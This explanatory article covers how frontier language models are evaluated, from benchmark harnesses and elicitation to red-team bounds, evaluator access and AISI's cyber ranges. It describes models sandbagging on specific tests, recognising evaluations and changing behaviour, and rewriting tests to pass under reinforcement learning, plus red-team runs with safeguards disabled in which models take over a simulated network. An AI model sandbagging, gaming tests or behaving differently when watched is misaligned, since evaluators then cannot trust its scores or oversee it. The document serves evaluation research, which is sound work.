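# Measuring what language models can do: elicitation, red-teaming and capability evaluation after reinforcement learning

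## What a capability evaluation measures, and what standard benchmarks miss

A capability evaluation tests what a trained AI model can do under stated conditions. Companies, governments and independent institutes evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to learn whether they can do things like write working software or break into a computer network. Some developers have committed to specific actions, such as tightening security, when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in an early-2025 call for proposals that evaluation methods were not mature enough to support such commitments.

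Capability evaluations usually use a standard benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with one protocol for running them and one overall score. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, has 198 difficult science questions with four answer choices each, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. Benchmarks are easy to run and compare, and they are good enough for many purposes, but they are a poor guide to the most a model can do.

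### How developers make a language model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. By the end of this stage it has learned a great deal, but it mostly continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses so that it answers questions and follows directions. In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a second model that imitates human preferences, or a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code.

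Post-training is everything that happens to a model after pre-training. The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to the summary in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and two checkpoints with the same product name can differ in ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to solve both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). An evaluation result therefore applies to the checkpoint tested, and readers need to know which checkpoint that was as well as the product name.

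### What goes into a score

The model is one input to a score among several. The evaluator also chooses the settings (the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the sampling, how much the model reasons before it answers) and the inference budget, meaning the tokens, time or money the model may spend on a task. Tokens are the text fragments that a model reads and writes. For tasks with many steps, the evaluator needs a scaffold, also called a harness: the program around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Then something has to grade the result. Written as a function, it looks like this:

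score = f(model, settings, scaffold, inference budget, scorer)

How much each input matters depends on the kind of task. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports tests of an open model on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and sampling temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance alone could explain because there were so few questions. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs bugs in real software projects, changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

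Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, concluding that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks when models are of similar strength. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, the six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other under one shared scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under that scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. The comparison favours their thesis, since the top six models on any leaderboard will have similar scores. Still, a difference of 9.5 points is enough to reorder the whole group.

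The effect also varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577).

The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score compares the model's performance with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model at six reasoning settings under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long.

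| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting greatly affects scores under one harness but hardly at all under the other. Because the two inputs interact, evaluators can't correct for a harness by adding a constant. Readers easily get this wrong. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, to scores from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW had itself published the comparison.

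The right harness depends on the question being asked. Most published benchmarks aim to put every model under the same conditions, which a shared, minimal harness does. ARC Prize offered this defence when OpenAI complained about its protocol, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. A capability evaluation usually aims to find the most a model can do, which requires the harness that suits that model best.

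### Capability, propensity and elicitation

Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, while propensity is what it tends to do when it could act otherwise. For example, a model may be able to write a persuasive lie but almost never do so.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. Their starting point is item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, where the chance of success on a task is

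P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the transition from failure to success, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. More ability never hurts. Propensities do not behave like that, because a model can have too much of one as well as too little. For these the chance of success is proportional to a product of two such curves,

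σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

where θ now stands for the strength of the tendency. The product is high only between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. Suppose a model has a liking for red objects and must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, the preference has to be much stronger. The model can count perfectly well in both cases.

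The researchers pushed six families of models towards one tendency or its opposite, then predicted how the models would do on tasks left out of the estimate. Propensity and capability together predicted success better than either did alone. The researchers deliberately chose easy tasks so that limited ability would not interfere, so the size of the effect on ordinary benchmarks is unknown. But part of a score may reflect what the model was inclined to do, which makes scores harder to interpret.

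Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform at its best. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Further training can also bring out a model's best performance.

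The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could reach with more elicitation. Nobody can observe the whole gap, because that would require knowing the best possible prompt, scaffold and budget. When a new technique raises the score, the gap must have been at least as large as the increase. If nothing the evaluator tries raises the score, the gap may be small, or the evaluator may not have found a technique that works.

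### Why a failure says less than a success

If a model repairs a program in a fair test, with no leaked answer or exploited scorer, then it can repair that program under those conditions at least some of the time. A single failure is only weak evidence that the model cannot do the task, because that claim covers every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might try. The model may lack the ability, but the failure could also come from a poor prompt, a missing tool, an exhausted budget, a refusal, a broken task or test environment, or deliberate underperformance.

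In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives a model the source code of a network scanner that misreads certain addresses, asks for a fix, and runs hidden tests on the result. The fix fails the tests, so the benchmark records a zero. The evaluator then opens the trajectory, the full record of the attempt, including the model's reasoning, actions and tool outputs.

A test run can stop partway, even when the model has made no mistake, because the system kills the process for using too much memory. Anthropic ran into this with a coding benchmark whose setup killed any container that went over its memory allowance, even for a moment. Most of the resulting errors were unrelated to whether the model could solve the task.

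With more memory, the second run exhausts its token budget while the model is still narrowing down the bug. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack built by AISI, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it.

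On the third run, the model writes a plausible fix but cannot test it, because the scaffold provides no way to run code. Missing tools can matter even on tasks that seem to require only reasoning. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a study of very hard mathematics problems, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system solved, and it was the only system with web search. Search is the likely explanation, but this is unproven because ChatGPT Agent also differed from the others in other ways.

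Even with access to a command line, a model can fail a test of whether it can fix a network scanner for reasons other than lack of ability. It may print a correct fix in its reply but leave the file unchanged because the prompt didn't specify where to put the fix. With a clearer prompt, it might refuse because a network scanner looks like a hacking tool. That refusal shows a propensity and leaves the ability unmeasured. The task itself may also be broken. The model could edit the right file and get the scanner working on every address the evaluator tries by hand, but still fail the hidden tests because they call a function by a name that appears nowhere in the instructions.

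That leaves two explanations. The model may have recognised the test and held back. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. The other explanation is that the model cannot fix the scanner. Inability comes last because no single observation shows it. The evaluator can infer it only after varying everything else and finding that the failure persists, and even then the inference rests on a judgement about how thorough the search was.

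A benchmark protocol does none of this. It records the zero and moves on to the next task.

### Where benchmarks fall short

Even a benchmark without broken tasks has a limited useful life. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models and their scores approach the highest level it seems to allow. The paper's saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index falls from near 1 when the leading models are indistinguishable to near 0 when they are well apart. Nearly half of the 60 text benchmarks studied showed saturation. It was more common in older benchmarks, and keeping the test questions private made little difference.

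FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how fast a benchmark can become saturated. It began as 50 research-level problems that can take specialists weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro then set a record of 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The last score comes from a corrected set of 43 problems, so it is not strictly comparable with the first, but a correction of that size can't explain the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

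The replacement, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, is at the opposite extreme. It gives each model $300 per problem to work on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. A model somewhat better at mathematics than Astra might score about the same as Astra on both benchmarks.

Standard benchmarks also struggle to measure performance on long tasks. METR, a research group in Berkeley, estimates the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The journalist Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that when Claude Opus 4.6 began to solve some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, so few tasks remained that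 were hard enough to show the model's limit. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it. Money is less help with Lee's other point, which is that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas a month of real work usually involves other people, changing goals and disagreement about whether the result is any good.

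The protocol can also prevent a model from completing tasks it could otherwise do. Many evaluations allow a modest number of tokens and a single submission, which McFadyen and colleagues compare to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. AISI found that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. More compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

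### Why reinforcement learning makes the problem sharper

When a model answers a multiple-choice question in one step, the evaluation protocol has few opportunities to affect its score. RL has produced models that work through hundreds of steps and come to depend on the conditions they trained under. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task and to summarise it when it gets too long. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded that reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past a limit, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. With retained reasoning and summaries, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own later results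 for GPT-6 Astra point the same way.

Newer models also make better use of large token budgets, so a fixed limit lowers their measured performance more than that of older models. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, one recent model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take humans around 40 minutes when it could use 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take around 4 hours when it could use 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend of progress was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who keeps the old limit so that results stay comparable will therefore underestimate both the newest model and the speed of progress.

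The last difficulty, by contrast, inflates scores. RL rewards whatever the scorer accepts. If a model passes the tests by rewriting them, it receives the same reward as for an honest solution, unless somebody has built a check for this. A model rewarded this way in training may do the same in an evaluation, where the scorer is often the same kind of program. Its failures may then understate what it can do while some of its successes overstate it, and the evaluator cannot count on the two errors cancelling out.

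## Deciding what claim the evaluation must support

Evaluators have to decide what they want to show before they run a test, because a result that settles one claim may be almost no evidence for another. One sound success is enough to establish a lower-bound claim about a model's ability, such as "This model can break into a small company's network." An upper-bound claim would be "No criminal could use this model to break into a small company's network." Failed attempts can't prove that claim, however many there are, because some untried method might still work.

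Decisions to release a model usually rest on upper-bound claims. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Evaluators can still make an upper-bound claim testable by narrowing it to specify who might misuse the model, what resources they would have, and a threshold for their probability of success.

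### Bounding people and bounding the model

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats every capability evaluation as an attempt to set an upper bound. The developer chooses a measure of risk, builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it, elicits the best performance it can on the proxy, and extrapolates to the real case. Human-bounding elicitation aims to bound what a person could get out of the model through prompting, scaffolding or further training. Generalisation-bounding elicitation aims to bound what the model might do if an input in real use triggers dangerous behaviour that no test input triggered. In both cases, the developer uses a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as the real thing.

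A company that uses a coding agent might worry about backdoors, which are hidden ways into its software. A malicious employee might ask the agent to write one, or the agent might insert one without being asked.

To put an upper limit on what the employee could do, the company hires a red team, a group that plays the attacker, and gives it the employee's access. The limit holds if the red team has at least the employee's skill, time and tools, and if conditions stay as they were during the test. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. An outsider can check this comparison of labour and skills. In the backdoor case, the red team may well be better at security than the employee but know less about the company's code, so it needs time to study the code first.

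Fixed conditions are harder to guarantee, because somebody may publish a better scaffold next month and make the red team's result out of date. The developer can repeat the evaluation periodically, but this helps only while the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can still respond to a worse result.

To put an upper bound on what the agent might do unasked, the company needs a different test from a red team playing the employee. It could take a reduced-refusal model, a version trained or configured to refuse less (often called "helpful-only"), tell it to insert backdoors, and count how many get past review. The count is an upper bound only if the model tries as hard on request as it would of its own accord. According to Redwood Research, this assumes that the developer has listed the ways the model might underperform, that helpful-only training has removed most of them, and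 that the rest are unlikely. A general aversion to harm would show up on many training tasks, so training would probably remove it. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could survive if the model did it only on backdoor tests.

The company could instead train the model to write good backdoors and then test it on new backdoor tasks. It then has to assume that a model which underperforms on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, that the training signal penalises underperformance, and that training removes it. The first assumption is weak when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training. If the collusion task is among the other five, training will never correct a model that sandbags only on collusion. The training signal can also fail, for example when graders can't tell an excellent backdoor from a mediocre one.

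Redwood Research thought that models at the time were incapable of such targeted sandbagging. If they are, prompting a reduced-refusal model is enough. Evaluators have to make that judgement again for each new model, because some models can now recognise a test.

### Choosing a reference actor

The reference actor is the person or group that an upper-bound claim is about. Zhang describes such actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five tiers. Technical sophistication runs from writing prompts to altering a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and beyond. Money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Rating each attribute separately makes it possible to describe uneven actors, such as a small extremist cell with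 little money or equipment but a lot of expertise and time.

The actor's profile determines how much elicitation the evaluator must do. If the actor can only write prompts, the evaluator has to search hard for good prompts but need not train the model. If the actor has the weights and can alter them, an evaluation without further training leaves out the most obvious attack. The actor's money limits the inference budget, and the consequences of being caught limit the number of attempts.

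Whether a result is worrying can depend on who is using the model and for what. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on professional-level hacking competition problems and estimated by extrapolation that it would need 367 attempts per problem to reach a 75% success rate. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would risk discovery long before then.

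Developers' safety policies are often vague about the skill and resources of the actors they have in mind. Of the twelve policies that Zhang compared, the most concrete came from the AI company Magic, which imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor. Without a description, an evaluator cannot tell whether the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success in 5 attempts (pass@5) or in 100 (pass@100). Microsoft promises to match its elicitation to the resources of the actors in its threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that commitment at 75% and recommended describing those resources in more detail.

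An evaluator who is unsure which actor matters can test several. AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to relate a model's capability to attackers' technical skill, expertise and computing power.

### Closed and open-weight models

Users reach a closed model through an interface, so the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw access. When a model's weights are open, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and train the model further, and the developer cannot take it back. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that developers should set lower capability thresholds for open-weight releases because they cannot rely on filters or monitoring to reduce the risk after release.

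For a closed model, the evaluator tests the product with its safeguards on, to see how well they hold, and a reduced-refusal version, to see what an attacker would gain by getting past them. For an open-weight model, the safeguards count for little, so the evaluator has to estimate what the model could do after an attacker modifies it. Tse and colleagues point out that only well-resourced actors can run and retrain the largest open models. But once one of them publishes a modified version, many others can use it, so the evaluator should assume the abilities of the most capable actor likely to share the result, even if the feared attacker is much less skilled.

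Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI specified such an actor. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good RL infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not train an equally good model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best training methods. The released version's scores would have been a poor guide to what such an attacker could achieve, because on one set of long-form questions about biological threats it scored zero by refusing to answer. The researchers acknowledge that small training sets and simple scaffolds may still have kept their results below what a real attacker could achieve.

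OpenAI also claimed that gpt-oss would add little to what open models already offered. This relative claim is easier to support than an absolute bound, but it gives weaker protection. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added only a little.

### Leaving a safety margin

Users and attackers may have years to work with a model that evaluators had for only weeks. In response, METR published guidelines for elicitation in 2024. METR wanted the score to reflect the performance people could plausibly reach by improving the model after its original training, because thieves or employees might modify the model, and users without the weights may still find clever prompts and tools. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to pass by tweaking the model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

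Evaluators need to fix only the failures that are easy to fix, then declare that they know of no approach that would predictably raise performance a lot. METR does not ask them to rule out that one of a hundred untried strategies would work, so a team can honestly make this declaration without knowing that nobody can do better.

A safety margin is meant to cover the rest. In its example protocol, METR (2024) has the developer decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, estimate the capability score at which a model would exceed it, and adjust the measured score upwards for later elicitation or training. In short, the developer may go ahead only if

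measured score + margin < danger threshold

If the safety argument requires 95% confidence and the 95% confidence interval still includes the threshold, the evaluators run more tests or treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

Choosing the size of the margin is the hard part. METR (2024) tried to measure it with GPT-4 on 195 tasks. The raw pre-trained model succeeded on 5% of them, and OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30%. METR then added better prompts and tools, and a second model to choose among eight actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. The result suggests that a model already trained to act as an agent needs a smaller margin than a raw one. But METR had only limited means of training GPT-4 further, and the result predates the RL-trained reasoning models. A margin based on better prompts and tools would not cover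 a new training method. This problem is lasting for models with open weights, because anyone can apply new training methods to them after release.

### Which version to test

METR advises evaluators to use the highest-performing version available or justify choosing another. The claim normally concerns the final checkpoint, which may not exist until shortly before release. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss and caution that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those for the released model. A later checkpoint may be more capable, as happened with Mythos Preview, so an evaluator who tests an earlier one to support an upper-bound claim should repeat at least part of the evaluation on the final checkpoint or widen the margin.

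Evaluators need a reduced-refusal version of a model when refusals would hide what it can do. Wallace and colleagues used such a version of OpenAI's o3 as a proxy for what an attacker could get from a closed model. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

### What outside evaluators need

An outside evaluator can support only the claims that its access allows it to test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have. It combines these into three levels, each including the access given at the level below.

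| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query the model, its checkpoints and helpful-only versions; read its reasoning; switch filters off | System prompt, outline of training data, summary of internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tune on the evaluator's own data; control sampling; see the probabilities of output tokens | Evaluation methods, tool and sampling settings | At least 20 business days |
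| AL3, white-box | Inspect and change internal states; fine-tune with any training objective | Full internal reports, detailed contents of training data, scaffold design | More than 20 business days |

AL1 may be enough for a lower-bound claim, because a success shows that the model has the ability, however the evaluator elicited it. AL1 can also support a bound on what attackers can achieve with prompts alone, but a bound that covers attackers who can fine-tune the model requires AL2. For a bound on the model's own behaviour, AL3 adds ways to look for abilities that don't show in its answers.

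The 20 days come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers should give evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to the Code's wording, but that wording is ambiguous and the match is their own interpretation. They report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and that none had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Developers have reason to be cautious, because even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. But when access is short, evaluators have no time to build new tests or repair failed runs, and may miss dangerous capabilities.

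### A specification for one cyber claim

The actor in the following hypothetical specification is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. This profile comes from a scale of attackers by the research organisation RAND, as Zhang summarises it.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | This attacker, using the model through its public interface, has less than an even chance of taking over a small company's network |
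| Actor | As above, with three weeks and no access to the weights; the model works unaided once the attack begins |
| Budget | Ten attempts at $1,000 each |
| Model version | Final checkpoint with reduced refusals and filters off |
| Task | A simulated network no harder to enter than a typical small company's |
| Danger threshold | 6.7% success per attempt |
| Margin | Half the threshold, so the measured rate must be below 3.3% |
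| Result that supports the claim | No success in 90 attempts |
| Result that refutes the claim | 11 or more successes in 90 attempts |

The limit of ten attempts reflects the attacker's budget and the risk of alerting the company. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which reaches 50% when p is 6.7%. The margin is a judgement about how much prompts and scaffolds may improve before the next evaluation.

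A red team at least as skilled as the attacker first spends three weeks improving the prompts and scaffold on practice networks. The evaluators then run the 90 attempts for $90,000. If all of them fail, the success rate is below 3.3% with 95% confidence. If eleven or more succeed, it is above 6.7% with the same confidence. One to ten successes leave the claim unproven, and the developer should treat the model as over the threshold unless the evaluators planned in advance for further attempts.

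The claim would also be wrong if another team with the same resources found a prompt that pushed the success rate above 6.7%, even after 90 failures. It would no longer apply if the developer published the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, because an attacker could then do things the red team never tried.

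## Building tasks that show capabilities benchmarks do not cover

The cyber specification above assumes that the simulated network is no harder to enter than a typical small company's. If it is harder, 90 failures are weak evidence about whether the model could enter the company's network. If someone has published a solution, a success may only show that the model remembered it. Evaluators often have to build such tasks themselves because no existing benchmark fits the claim.

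AISI began with public capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were unrealistic and fairly simple, and that they poorly represented the monitoring a real intruder has to avoid. AISI therefore now builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for the model to attack.

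### What a good task needs

An evaluator starts from the claim and lists what the person or model it describes would have to do. Tests can rarely cover the whole list, and how much an omission matters depends on the claim. AISI notes, for example, that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that can't take over an undefended network even with good elicitation is very unlikely to take over the same network with defenders, so leaving out defenders does little to weaken an upper-bound claim. It weakens a lower-bound claim much more, because a success without defenders may not carry over to a defended network.

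Evaluators keep their tasks private because published solutions end up in training data. They may also cut off internet access during the test so that the model can't look up the answer. But keeping tasks private also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them, so someone other than the task's builder should check each one.

The check for success should rely on evidence such as hidden software tests or a laboratory measurement, not on the model's own account of what it did. This requirement excludes a lot of ordinary work. A program can easily check whether a model has obtained a particular password, but not whether the model gave a client wise advice.

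Before using a task, the evaluator should ask a skilled person who did not build it to try it with the same instructions and tools as the model. If she succeeds, the task is possible, the instructions are sufficient, and the time she takes is a measure of its difficulty. Without this human baseline, the evaluator cannot rule out that a model failed because nobody could have succeeded.

A set of tasks should run from ones that current models can solve to ones well beyond them, or it will soon stop distinguishing between models. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, grades the tasks in its FrontierCyber suite from Easy to Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

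| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite tasks leave plenty of room to measure a stronger model. A separate Irregular suite of 22 narrower tasks leaves almost none, since GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. The difficulty grades don't work well as a scale. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Chance may explain some of this, but such grades can also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model.

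### Timing people on the same tasks

METR uses a measured quantity in place of such grades: the time a skilled person takes to complete the task. Models attempt the same tasks, most of which involve software, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human completion time, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function described earlier. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results. It uses the logarithm of time so that going from 5 to 10 minutes counts as much as going from 5 to 10 hours.

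For a task with t equal to h, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%. This makes h the 50% time horizon. For the chance to be 80%, β(ln h − ln t) has to equal ln 4, so

80% time horizon = h ÷ 4^(1/β)

The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The following table shows two hypothetical models, each with a 50% horizon of 4 hours.

| Human completion time | Success with β = 1 | Success with β = 0.5 |
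|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

The model with the steeper curve has an 80% horizon of 1 hour, and the other's is 15 minutes. A company that wants to hand over work without checking it should care about the 80% horizon or a stricter one. For an attacker who can retry after each failure, a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour task may be enough.

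The horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans, not by how long the model runs. A model with a 4-hour horizon might finish a 4-hour task in ten minutes.

METR's time-horizon estimates become very uncertain for the strongest models because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model solves nearly everything shorter, its horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, depends mostly on those five. Suppose it solves three of them. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on tasks of that kind then runs from about 15% to 95%, which is consistent with a horizon well below 16 hours or far above it. Running the model more times on the same five tasks would measure its performance on them more precisely but would reveal little about other long tasks. Because the curve is fitted to the logarithm of task length, an error in the fit multiplies or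 divides the horizon, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended much further above the estimate than below it.

The 80% horizon lies at shorter task lengths, where METR has more tasks, so sampling error is less of a problem, but broken tasks matter more. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible as written, even a perfect model fails 10% of the time, which is half the failures an 80% horizon allows. Cheating can distort both horizons, and GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is in dispute.

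A model's measured time horizon also depends on whom METR times. A contractor new to a software project may spend hours learning the code before fixing a bug that its regular maintainer could fix in minutes. If METR times the contractor, the task counts as long, and a model that solves it gets a longer horizon than if METR had timed the maintainer. For tasks that take weeks, evaluators may have to estimate the length instead of timing anyone, which adds an error that the confidence interval may not include.

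Even a precise time horizon would apply only to tidy tasks like METR's, and would be weak evidence that a model can do messier real work of the same length. The trend in horizons may be more reliable than any single model's horizon, because every model is tested under the same artificial conditions. AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. But if models are improving faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones, this trend also overstates their progress on real work.

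### Zero Energy, a simulated company network

A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a long operation in which each step depends on earlier ones. In AISI's earlier ranges, including The Last Ones, experts planted a chain of weaknesses that led from the starting point to the goal, so they knew a solution existed. Real companies' networks have no deliberately planted route, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, published in December 2026, reports results from a range without one.

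AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate environments for office work, system administration and research. TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* explains that controlling the office computers does not give someone control of the research systems. The defences included dedicated workstations for administrators and software that blocks malware. The experts who examined the network had found no complete way through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

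The model was told to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research environment, with no hints about how to do it. It could use existing analysis tools and write its own, but had no human help or internet access. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what they would do for an ordinary customer.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the median times and costs from AISI's technical report. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts.

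| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its slowest took nearly 59 hours. Cost estimates use OpenAI's prices on 17 November and exclude hosting the range and monitoring the models. The attacker specified above, with $10,000 to spend, could afford about 60 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

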